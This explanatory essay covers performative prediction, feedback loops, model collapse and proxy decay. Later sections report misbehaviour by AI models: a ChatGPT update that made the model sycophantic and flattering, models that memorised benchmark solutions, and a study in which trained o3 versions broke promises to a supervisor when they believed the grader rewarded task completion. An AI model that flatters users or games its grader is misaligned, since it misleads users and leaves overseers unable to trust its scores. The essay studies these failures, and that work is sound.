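The problem is much older than machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace it to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an economic forecast with enough authority would change the very economy it described. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can still come true. Suppose that a forecast of a bridge's share of traffic puts some drivers off, so that

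actual share = 0.9 − 0.5 · forecast

A forecast of 80% leads to a share of 50%, but a forecast of 60% leads to a share of 60%. At least one forecast matches the share it produces whenever the share changes without sudden jumps as the forecast changes.

A deployed model's predictions can affect both who uses the system and what happens to those people. Researchers write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that appears when that model is in use. The rule D, called the *distribution map*, assigns a distribution to every possible model. The basic theory assumes that only the deployed model changes the distribution and that earlier models have no lasting effect, so the same model always produces the same distribution. The assumption about earlier models fails when users form habits, and several later versions of the theory drop it.

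### Stable models and optimal models

Let Risk(θ, D) be the average loss of model θ on data D, where the loss is a measure of how bad a prediction is, such as the squared error. There are two natural ways to define a good model:

- A model θ_S is *performatively stable* if no model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ_S)).
- A model θ_O is *performatively optimal* if no model has a lower Risk(θ, D(θ)).

If engineers deploy a stable model, collect new data and retrain, they get the same model back. An optimal model has the lowest loss on the data that result from its own deployment. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that stability is much easier to check, because engineers need only the data that the current model produces. To check optimality, they would have to know what data every other model would produce.

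Perdomo and colleagues, who founded this field in 2020, proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

ε · L / γ < 1

Here ε limits how far the data move when the model's parameters move by one unit. L limits how much a change in the data changes the slope of the loss, and γ is the smallest upward curvature of the loss around its minimum. So retraining settles if the data respond weakly to the model and the loss has a clear minimum.

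In the proof, two models that differ by one unit produce data that differ by at most ε, so the slopes of the loss differ by at most ε · L. Because the loss curves by at least γ, the best models for the two sets of data differ by at most ε · L / γ. If this ratio is 0.5, each round at least halves the distance to the stable model, and after ten rounds at most 1/1,024 of the original distance remains. The theorem assumes that engineers have unlimited data in each round and find the best model exactly.

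A stable model need not be a good one. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, constructed a case in which retraining converges to the worst model available. In a version with simple numbers, the model is a single number θ between −1 and 1, every data point equals z, and

loss = 0.5 · θ² − θ · z

z = 0.75 · θ

For any fixed z, the best choice is θ = z. Engineers who start at θ = 1 therefore retrain to 0.75, then to 0.56, and approach 0. The condition holds, with a ratio of 0.75. But the loss after deployment is 0.5 · θ² − 0.75 · θ² = −0.25 · θ², which is highest at 0. The loss rises in every round, from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08, although each new model is the best one for its training data.

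This example is artificial, and the stable and optimal models are usually close together when a model barely affects its data. Still, it shows that engineers cannot tell from current data alone whether a very different model would do better. Miller and colleagues compare a stable model to an echo chamber, where people hear nothing that challenges their ideas. They suggest estimating how the data change with the deployed model, then choosing a model that accounts for this change. This requires deploying different models, some of which will be worse than the current one.

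An optimal model is not necessarily good for the people it affects. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways to reduce the loss after deployment. *Learning* means fitting the present data better, and *steering* means moving the data towards a distribution that is easier to predict or otherwise suits the model's owner. A video service could improve its predictions by learning viewers' tastes or by making those tastes more alike, and both would count as progress towards performative optimality.

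### When the model's influence is strong

A ranking has a large effect on what people watch, so the requirement of a weak response may fail for exactly the systems that matter most here. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, therefore makes a different assumption, that part of every outcome does not depend on the model. For a video, this *stable signal* might be its quality. Write f* for the stable signal, f for the current prediction, and measure watch time relative to an average video, so that

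average outcome = α · f* + β · f

α is the strength of the stable signal, and β is the strength of the feedback. The feedback is positive if the service shows videos with high predictions more prominently and people then watch them longer.

Suppose engineers retrain by minimising the squared error plus a penalty on large predictions. For one video, let m be the average outcome under the current model and p the new prediction. Apart from a constant, training minimises

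(p − m)² + δ · p²

where δ sets the size of the penalty. The slope of this expression is 2(p − m) + 2δp, which is zero when p = m / (1 + δ). Replacing m with the average outcome gives the rule for each round of retraining:

f_next = (α · f* + β · f) / (1 + δ)

Predictions stop changing when f_next = f, which happens at

f = α / (1 + δ − β) · f*

Each round multiplies the distance from this point by β / (1 + δ). With positive feedback, retraining therefore converges if β is less than 1 + δ.

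Take α = 0.2 and β = 1.5, so that the feedback is far stronger than the stable signal. For a video with f* = 1 and a first prediction of 0, the predictions are:

| Rounds of retraining | No penalty (δ = 0) | Penalty (δ = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2.64 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 22.67 | 0.38 |
| Limit | None | 0.40 |

Without a penalty, each prediction raises the outcome by more than the prediction's own value, and the predictions grow without limit. With a penalty of δ = 1, the predictions converge to 0.4 f*, and each round of retraining multiplies their remaining distance from that value by 0.75. Engineers normally add such a penalty to keep a model from fitting noise in its training data, but here it weakens the feedback loop.

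The resulting model ranks the videos correctly, because every prediction is the same multiple of f*. But it underestimates watch time by half, since the average outcome is 0.2 f* + 1.5 · 0.4 f* = 0.8 f*, twice the prediction. That may not matter to a service that only needs to rank videos, but a hospital that treats patients above a certain risk needs accurate risk estimates.

A stable model also exists without the penalty, at −0.4 f*. It predicts every outcome exactly, since 0.2 f* − 1.5 · 0.4 f* = −0.4 f*, and it ranks the videos from worst to best. Retraining moves away from this model unless it starts exactly there, so retraining may not reach a stable model even when one exists.

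Instead of using a penalty, engineers can rescale all predictions to a fixed overall size after each round. Hardt proves that this recovers the correct order from almost any starting point, however strong the positive feedback, though more slowly as the feedback grows. Each round multiplies the difference in direction from f*, measured using half the angle between the predictions and f*, by at most β / (α + β), which is 0.88 in this example.

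Engineers can also calculate the strength of the feedback from two rounds of retraining. Without a penalty, the prediction in the table rises by 0.2 in the first round and by 0.3 in the second. Dividing the second change by the first gives β, which is 1.5. Subtracting 1.5 times the first prediction from the second gives α · f*, which is 0.2. This method works even when the predictions diverge, but it fails if outside conditions change between rounds, because the change in the predictions then has two causes.

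### Accurate predictions in the wrong order

Hardt concludes that retraining preserves the ranking even when the numbers are wrong. That is true if the feedback is equally strong for every video, which is unlikely in a real feed. A prominent position might help a clip with an eye-catching first second much more than a lecture that people search for by name.

Hardt's equations also cover this case. Let s be a video's stable signal, now including its strength α, and let b be the strength of its own feedback. Without a penalty, the prediction settles where

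p = s + b · p, so p = s / (1 − b)

Suppose video A has a stable signal of 1.0 and a feedback strength of 0.2, while video B has a signal of 0.8 and a feedback strength of 0.6. Both predictions start at 0.

| Rounds of retraining | Prediction for A | Prediction for B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | A |
| 2 | 1.20 | 1.28 | B |
| 3 | 1.24 | 1.57 | B |
| Limit | 1.25 | 2.00 | B |

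The first retrained model has the right order, but further retraining reverses it. The predictions converge to values that match the observed outcomes exactly (1.0 + 0.2 · 1.25 = 1.25 and 0.8 + 0.6 · 2.0 = 2.0), so a team that compared predictions with outcomes would find no error. Whether the final order is wrong depends on the service's goal. Ranking B first may be correct if the goal is the most watch time. But if the goal is to show the better video, and watch time is only a proxy for that, the loop has made watch time a worse proxy without making the model any less accurate.

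A penalty with δ above 1.2 puts A back ahead of B in this case too. But a penalty that large pushes both predictions below half of the actual outcomes, so engineers who chose δ by testing accuracy would set it to zero. They could instead calculate the feedback for each video from two rounds, as before. A's prediction rises by 1.0 and then 0.2, and B's by 0.8 and then 0.48. Dividing the second rise by the first gives the correct strengths of 0.2 and 0.6. If outside conditions might change between rounds, Wager and colleagues' added-noise test would be safer.

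Self-fulfilling predictions look accurate, so falling errors can be a symptom of a feedback loop. Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov (2024), in *A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect in Machine Learning*, mention a model that predicts house prices and learns from sales it influenced. In their mathematical model, repeated retraining can shrink the errors towards zero or spread them ever more widely. They tested the theory only on synthetic data, so their tests do not show which result is more common in practice.

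### Bias amplification and calibration

In a *data feedback loop*, a model's outputs become part of the training data for later models. Some researchers have found that these loops amplify bias or end in *model collapse*, in which models trained on generated data lose quality and variety, while others have proved that the models settle close to the real data. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (2026) summarises conflicting results for training on a mixture of real and generated data. In some studies a small proportion of generated data did significant harm, in others the mixture reduced or prevented collapse, and in some settings the generated data were useful.

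Two quantities explain much of the conflict: how much new error each round of training adds, and how much outside information arrives to correct it. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) gives an example of how training can add error. Suppose a dataset contains 200 photos of nurses and 100 of doctors, and the photos give no clue to who is which. A classifier trained to maximize accuracy will label everyone a nurse. If 300 new photos with its labels are added to the dataset, the share labeled as nurses rises from 67% to 83%. A classifier that labels a random two-thirds of the new photos as nurses is less accurate, but the share stays at 67%.

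Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the models it produces have about the same bias as their training data. Suppose the two biases never differ by more than e, and that each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the latest model. If e does not grow as the dataset does, the bias of the predictions will always stay within

e · (m + k) / m

of its original level. A simplified case, in which each model trains only on the newest examples, shows where this limit comes from. Let a be the share of examples that people label, which is m / (m + k). The human labels remove a fraction a of the accumulated bias in each round, and training adds up to e. These balance when the bias is e / a. If people label a fifth of the examples, a small error of one percentage point per round can grow to five points, but no further.

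The size of e made a great difference in experiments. The first experiment used small pictures of animals and vehicles, half of which showed dogs. After 90 rounds in which the model labelled 80% of the new pictures, the share it called dogs had risen by only 0.8 percentage points. When it labelled 50%, the share rose by 0.3 percentage points. The model's accuracy improved in both cases because the dataset had grown tenfold, so without retraining it would have been less accurate.

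The second experiment used photos of activities in which about 70% of the people were labelled female. Before any feedback, the first model labelled 90% of the people female. After 16 rounds, the figure was 97% if the model labelled 80% of the new photos, and 95% if it labelled half. Most of the bias therefore came from ordinary training, and the loop added five to seven points. In activities with mostly male labels, the predictions became more male at the same time, so an average over all activities could have hidden both changes.

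The third experiment retrained the language model GPT-2 on its own sentence completions for 13 rounds. One version used *sampling*, which chooses each word at random in proportion to its estimated probability, after excluding the least likely words. The other used *beam search*, which looks for the most probable text as a whole. The researchers counted quotation marks as a sign of repetitive text. With sampling, the average per completion rose from 0.4 to 0.6. With beam search, it rose from 2.5 to 5.7, which exceeded the theoretical limit, presumably because beam search does not meet the calibration condition.

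Amplification can also be beneficial. Text generated with beam search was toxic less often than the training data, and the rate fell further over the rounds, from 14.5% to 11.5%. Training the model for five times as long, until it had largely memorised its data, reduced the final count of quotation marks from 5.7 to 0.8. But this made the model far worse at predicting new text, so longer training is more useful as a test of the theory than as a remedy.

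### Model collapse and the supply of real data

The best-known warnings about model collapse date from 2024. *Preventing Model Collapse via Contraction-Conditioned Neural Filters* (2025) cites Shumailov et al. and Alemohammad et al. for the finding that generative models trained repeatedly on their own outputs lose performance and diversity. The models gradually forget the original data and produce uniform, often meaningless results.

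Chance alone can start this process. If a word makes up one in every 1,000 words that a model writes, and the next model trains on a sample of 1,000 words, there is about a 37% chance (0.999^1000) that the sample lacks the word. If the next model then gives the word a probability of zero, the word can never return, because all later training data come from models that do not use it. Over many rounds, more and more rare words disappear. The same can happen with real training sets, which are vastly larger but also contain vastly rarer facts and phrases.

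*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three causes of the error that builds up with repeated retraining: samples are finite, the type of model may be too limited to represent the real data, and training does not find the best possible model. It calls collapse inevitable when models train only on generated data.

Hardt's analysis of the same loop reaches seemingly contradictory results because it assumes unlimited data and perfect training. None of the three errors occurs, so e and e / a are both zero in the simplified formula. Under these assumptions, a language model trained only on its own outputs does not change, and one trained with a fixed share of real data converges to the real distribution. With 10% real data, each round removes 10% of the remaining gap, which leaves about a tenth of the original gap after 22 rounds.

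With finite data and imperfect training, a 10% share of fresh data may be too small. *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate data by gradually removing noise. When fresh data made up 10% of each training set, errors accumulated and the models' outputs became increasingly dispersed. The simplified formula may explain this result, since the accumulated error can reach ten times the error from a single round when a = 10%, and 100 times when a = 1%.

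Real data can therefore prevent collapse, but a small amount may not be enough. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite a result by Bertrand and colleagues that retraining converges if the amount of generated data is small enough. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) calculates that preventing collapse takes more human data than earlier work had implied. No single percentage will suit every system, because e depends on the model, the amount of data and how the model generates its outputs. The word "collapse" also has several meanings. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses it for any loss significantly larger than the same amount of natural data would give, so a model can meet that definition long before it produces nonsense.

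Another remedy is to keep all earlier data and add to them. According to *SynthSentry* (2026), accumulating real data alongside generated data prevents the damage from repeated training. The original examples stay in the pool, so a rare word cannot vanish by chance, but early mistakes stay too. Hardt calculates that if the first dataset was biased and 10% of each later addition is real, the bias remaining after t rounds is roughly proportional to t to the power of −0.1. Halving it would take about 1,000 times as many rounds. If engineers instead replaced the data every round, with the same share of real data, they could halve the bias in seven rounds.

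All of this assumes that engineers know which data are real. *SynthSentry* notes that the existing remedies require control of the loop, knowledge of the model that generated the data, or labels. A team that collects text from the web may have none of these. Some companies can at least recognise their own outputs. Taori and Hashimoto report that Google researchers, worried about training a translation model on its own online translations, began to mark its outputs with a hidden signature.

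### Training on the whole history

The models described so far respond mostly to the latest data, so retraining can swing back and forth when a small change in a prediction causes a large change in the outcome. In Wisconsin, for example, schools can offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite evidence that graduation rates jump at this cutoff.

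Repeated retraining may never settle, as with a model that makes a single prediction between 0 and 1. The outcome is 1 if the prediction is at most 0.5, and 0 if it is higher. If engineers train each new model only on the latest outcome, a prediction of 0 leads to an outcome of 1, so the next model predicts 1, which leads to an outcome of 0, and the cycle repeats forever. No stable model exists. If engineers train on all past outcomes instead, each model predicts their average. Starting from 0, the predictions are then 0, 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, and they approach 1/2, which is also the optimal prediction.

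Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result, which makes no assumption about how people respond to the predictions and so covers strong feedback and sudden jumps. The *regret* of a series of models is their total loss minus the total loss of the best single model, judged afterwards on the same data. With many standard training methods, the average regret per round approaches zero. If engineers keep all the models from such a series and choose one at random for each new case, the resulting *mixture* is approximately stable, meaning that no single model would beat it by more than the average regret on the data that the mixture brings about.

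The result weakens the argument that strong feedback must make retraining unstable, but it does not show that feedback is harmless. The mixture is stable in the same sense as before, so it can be far from optimal. The standard guarantees of small regret also rely on convex losses, which large neural networks do not have. A school might also struggle to justify choosing at random among old models, since two students with identical records could receive different predictions.

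Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami (2024), in *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction*, also found that older data helps. Combining datasets from several past deployments led to a single stable model for a broader class of problems, and did so faster in experiments. Both approaches require old data that includes the outcomes engineers need.

### Outcomes seen only for accepted cases

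A lender has repayment records only for the applicants it accepted. Labels that exist only for accepted cases are called *selective labels*. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove that retraining on accepted cases alone can lead to a model as far from the stable one as the range of possible models allows, even if the predictions don't affect anyone's behaviour.

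In their example, 10% of applicants are in group 1 and 90% are in group 2, and everyone in both groups would repay. The lender's model is too simple to represent this. It has one parameter θ, between 0 and some maximum, and gives group 1 a score of θ and group 2 a score of −θ. A score of 0 means a 50% chance of repayment, and the lender accepts anyone whose score is at least 0.

If the lender could see every outcome, it would set θ to 0, because any higher value makes the predictions worse for the larger group. It would accept everybody. But if it starts with any θ above 0, it accepts only group 1. All of these borrowers repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. With a maximum of 3, the model predicts a 95% chance of repayment for group 1 and a 5% chance for group 2. The lender then turns away 90% of applicants, all of whom would have repaid, and the data from accepted borrowers seem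 to confirm the model's predictions.

This example explains another part of the disagreement about retraining. The theorem of Perdomo and colleagues assumes that engineers see outcomes from the whole distribution D(θ), and Hardt's equations use the average outcome for every video. But in lending, the model's decisions hide some of the outcomes that could correct it. More real data would not help if they all came from accepted applicants. In predictive policing, data on crime have a similar gap in places without patrols.

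Valdrighi and colleagues propose a cautious form of retraining. For each rejected applicant, they estimate the lowest and highest plausible chance of repayment from similar people whom the lender accepted, then train the model against the worse possibility. They tested this in a simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. For the average rejected applicant, the plausible range narrowed to between 16% and 24%. Of the methods they compared, this one came closest to the stable model that a lender who could see every outcome would reach. Combining data from past deployments, as Khorsandi and colleagues do, gave almost the same result as using only the latest accepted applicants.

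The method requires knowing how quickly the chance of repayment can change between similar applicants. In the main experiments, Valdrighi and colleagues supplied this rate. When they set it 50% too high, the final model's distance from the stable model rose from 0.21 to 0.28, but its loss hardly changed. A real lender cannot learn the rate from accepted applicants alone, because repayment may change abruptly just below the cutoff, where the lender has no records. In a further experiment, the researchers estimated the rate by accepting a small number of applicants at random. A lender who did this would make some loans to people with a low predicted chance of repayment and would bear any losses.

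## How proxies lose their value

*Proxy decay* occurs when the link between a proxy and its target weakens over time, so that a good score on the proxy no longer indicates a good result. For example, a retrained video ranker can predict watch time perfectly and still put the less valuable video first if watch time has become a worse proxy for value.

A proxy and the system it monitors can each decay without the other. Suppose a video service wants satisfied viewers and monitors its click rate, which is easy to measure. It also runs an occasional, expensive survey to find out how many viewers are satisfied.

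| Situation | Satisfied viewers | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 60% | 10% |
| Recommendations get worse | 48% | 8% |
| Thumbnails promise more | 60% | 12.5% |
| Both | 48% | 10% |

When the recommendations get worse, the click rate falls in proportion, so the proxy still works. Thumbnails that promise more raise the click rate without satisfying more viewers, so the team sees an improvement that has not happened. The most dangerous case is when both changes occur together, because the click rate stays at its launch level even though the service has lost a fifth of its satisfied viewers.

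### Four ways a good reading can mislead

Sometimes changes outside the system alter the relationship between a proxy and its target. If more people play videos in the background while they cook, a minute of watch time becomes weaker evidence of interest, even though nobody has tried to influence watch time. A team can correct for this by comparing the proxy with new measurements of the target.

Selecting or training on the proxy also weakens its link to the target, an effect called *Goodhart's law*. Comparing the proxy with the target again and correcting it helps less here, because the next round of training will exploit the errors in the corrected proxy too.

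A system's outputs can also become part of the measurement. Suppose a model is right in 80% of cases, and labelers who don't see its answers confirm this. If they start seeing the model's answer first and accept half of its mistakes, the measured accuracy rises to 90% with no change in the model. An agent that grades its own work is an extreme case, and accuracy estimates based on a model's own confidence have a similar weakness.

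In other cases, the proxy never covered the kind of failure that now matters. Anthropic's tests of Claude Code, for example, did not check whether the agent kept its reasoning after an idle hour. Strictly speaking, this is a gap in coverage rather than proxy decay, because the tests still measured what they always had. Recalibrating an old measurement cannot close such a gap, because it contains no information about the new failure.

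### Goodhart's law in a chatbot's score

As *Embedded Agency* (2019) recounts, the economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a pattern in past data tends to break down once people use it to control something. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reformulated the idea and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The usual wording today is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

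To see how this happens, suppose each of a chatbot's answers gets a score:

score = quality + agreeableness

Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, quality, which is the target, and something other than quality. Among existing answers, the two parts are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The correlation between score and quality is then 0.71, which many teams would find reassuring.

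In the first case, the system chooses among existing answers. If it takes the highest-scoring of ten, the average score is 2.2, half from quality and half from agreeableness. Choosing from 1,000 raises the average to 4.6, again in equal parts, so quality improves by only half as much as the score. Selection also weakens the correlation between score and quality, to 0.38 among the top tenth of answers, because these have similar scores but still differ widely in quality. The team can correct for agreeableness by halving each score, which gives the average quality of answers with that score.

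When training can change the answers, the easiest way to raise the score may be to tell users that they are right. If each extra point of agreeableness lowers quality by 0.2, because users are sometimes wrong, the score still rises by 0.8 per point, so training keeps making the answers more agreeable.

| Method | Quality | Agreeableness | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average existing answer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
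| Best of 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Best of 1,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| Training that adds 6 points of agreeableness | −1.2 | 6.0 | 4.8 |

The trained model has the highest score but the lowest quality. The earlier correction, halving the score, fails here because it would predict a quality of 2.4. It relied on a correlation that described how answers happened to vary before training, which doesn't show what would happen if training raised one part of the score.

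Selection alone can also do harm if a few answers have very misleading scores. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved that the result depends on how often the measure and the goal differ enormously, which is the tail of their discrepancy. They call the law *weak* when further optimisation is useless for the goal, and *strong* when it is harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a phrase that adds ten points to the score without affecting quality. A system that picks the highest-scoring of 100 answers seldom encounters the phrase, and its choices have an average quality of about 1.6. If it picks from 10,000 answers, about ten will contain the phrase and one of those will have the highest score, so average quality falls to about 1.1.

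Manheim and Garrabrant's 2018 taxonomy names these effects, and *Embedded Agency* explains the terms. Choosing among existing answers leads to *regressional* Goodhart, the loss that comes with any imperfect correlation. A basketball team that picks players by height alone has the same problem. The misleading phrase is an example of *extremal* Goodhart, in which strong selection reaches unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.

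Raising agreeableness directly is an example of *causal* Goodhart, in which the proxy and the goal are correlated but changing one need not change the other. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be longer, a scoring model may learn to score longer answers higher, and training against it then produces longer answers that are no better. In *adversarial* Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. The models in that study were too weak to do this.

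### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, an update to the model GPT-4o made OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT noticeably *sycophantic*, or too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much emphasis on short-term feedback and put ChatGPT's weekly users at about 500 million. A fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the update passed the company's review.

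OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

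OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on prepared questions, generally looked good before launch. Openai also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its release tests measured it. The company weighed a few subjective impressions against good test results and chose to launch.

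The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday the company began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Several of the four problems overlapped here. The thumbs-up reward is a case of Goodhart's law, since people sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one. The A/B test could not correct this error because it also relied on thumbs-up ratings, along with users' preferences between answers and how much they used the product, and a model that had learned to please its users would do well on all three. The offline evaluations had a coverage gap. The outside world had also changed, since people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more often than a year before. That made flattery more dangerous,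 but it is unclear whether it also made ratings a worse measure of quality. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that ChatGPT's earlier answers had changed how people rated new ones.

OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment. It did not say how much each change contributed, and it published no measurements of sycophancy from before or after the update. The testers' unease was the only warning before launch, but OpenAI did not report how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out well. It now plans to let such judgements block a launch even when the metrics look good, and it is adding tests for sycophancy.

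### How a coding benchmark wore out

A benchmark can lose its value even if nobody changes it. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, consists of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of each problem and the code as it was before the fix, and hidden tests check its solution. The benchmark became a standard measure of progress in programming, but OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*.

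The best score on the benchmark had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the description never mentioned, such as a specific function name. The faulty tasks make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The faults had been there from the start, but they mattered more as models improved, because they could account for most of the remaining failures.

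The link between score and skill had also weakened. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on public code. Every leading model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact wording for some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model's reasoning showed that it had learned the parameter from the project's release notes. Training on a test's content raises the score without a matching gain in ability, which is a form of Goodhart's law that requires no intention to cheat.

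OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, on which the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. An automated review had flagged 27.4% of them. To reach 80.3%, the leading model must have passed some of the flagged tasks, equal to at least 7.7% of the benchmark. This is possible because, while some broken tests were too strict, others checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

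Developers may reject code even when it passes sound tests. For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 changes written by AI models from 2024 and 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change. They were strict, and would have accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that their projects had actually adopted. After METR adjusted for this, the rejection rate for model-written changes that had passed the tests was still about half. On average, the models' pass rates were 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automated tests.

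Some changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others were poorly written. The tests never measured how well code was written, so that part of the difference is a coverage gap. A difference that grew over time would be evidence of proxy decay. METR estimated that pass rates rose 9.6 points a year more slowly under maintainer review than on the tests, but this result is weak because the estimate fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, when METR included only models that were the best available when released. METR adds that maintainers' standards may change as agents write and review more code. The systems' outputs would then affect even this more careful measurement.

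### Models that aim at the grader

A model may learn to do whatever it believes its grader will reward. It keeps scoring well as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, so the developers cannot use its scores to distinguish it from a model that shares their aims. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of model by changing what models believed about the grader.

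One experiment used versions of o3 from different stages of a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Two copies of each version were fine-tuned on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the opposite. In the test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing a programming task.

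| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

An ordinary honesty test is like the last column because its grader rewards honesty. In that column, the late version keeps 91% of its promises, compared with 76% for the early version. But the late version's honesty depends far more on what it predicts the grader will reward, so the test score would rise while becoming a worse guide to behaviour elsewhere.

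Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend in harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 evaluations, the grader's influence grew during training, while conflicts that did not involve the grader changed much less. The growth was clear on some evaluations but uncertain on others. The study covers one training run, and its versions of o3 lacked the safety training that might have reduced the effect. It still shows that a model can become more sensitive to its grader without a drop in score that would reveal the change.

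### What makes a good substitute measure

Medical researchers have long dealt with misleading proxies. Trials that wait for deaths can take years, so researchers sometimes measure a substitute for the true outcome, called a *surrogate endpoint*. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested drugs that reduce irregular heartbeats, which are associated with cardiac death. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports that 1,498 heart attack survivors received either one of the drugs or a placebo. The risk of death was 2.5 times as high with the drugs, and the trial ended early. *Incorporating Covariates into Measures of Surrogate Paradox Risk* describes this as a *surrogate paradox*, in which a treatment improves a surrogate associated with better outcomes but worsens the outcome itself.

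In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. Let Z be the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome. As *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* summarises them, Z must affect both S and T, T must depend on S, and

P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

The equation means that once we know the surrogate, knowing the treatment does not improve our prediction of the outcome. This condition failed for the heart drugs because they affected survival in ways that the count of irregular beats did not capture. A surrogate can satisfy the criteria for one treatment but not for another.

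A high past correlation supports only the requirement that T depends on S. In a simple linear case,

effect on target = b · (effect on proxy) + d

Here b is how much the target changes when something raises the proxy by one unit, and d is any effect on the target that bypasses the proxy. Prentice's equation requires d to be zero. Past data may also give the wrong b if something else affects both the proxy and the target, as *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) points out.

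For example, a video service's logs may show that people make two more visits later for each extra hour they watch in their first week. Part of the reason is that people with more free time do more of both, so an hour that the service adds might lead to only half an extra visit on average. If new thumbnails add an hour of watching but disappoint viewers enough that they make one fewer visit, the true effect is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 visits, while an estimate based on the logs would be a gain of two.

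Using several short-term measurements can capture more of the effect. *The Surrogate Index* (Athey, Chetty and colleagues, 2019) combines them into a prediction of the long-term outcome. In a Californian job-training experiment, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists the method's three assumptions. First, nothing unmeasured may influence both who gets the treatment and the outcomes, which random assignment ensures. Second, the short-term measurements must carry all of the treatment's effect, as Prentice required. Third, the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes must be the same in the old data and the new experiment. Proxy decay would violate this third assumption.

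Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool*, used 200 experiments at Netflix to compare such predictions, made after 14 days, with results after 63 days. The conclusions agreed about 95% of the time, mostly that a change had no clear effect. The early predictions identified only 65% of the changes that deserved a launch after 63 days. The later results did not justify 21% of the launches that the early predictions recommended, though none of those changes was clearly harmful after 63 days. The comparison somewhat favours the early predictions, because the 63-day average includes the first 14 days.

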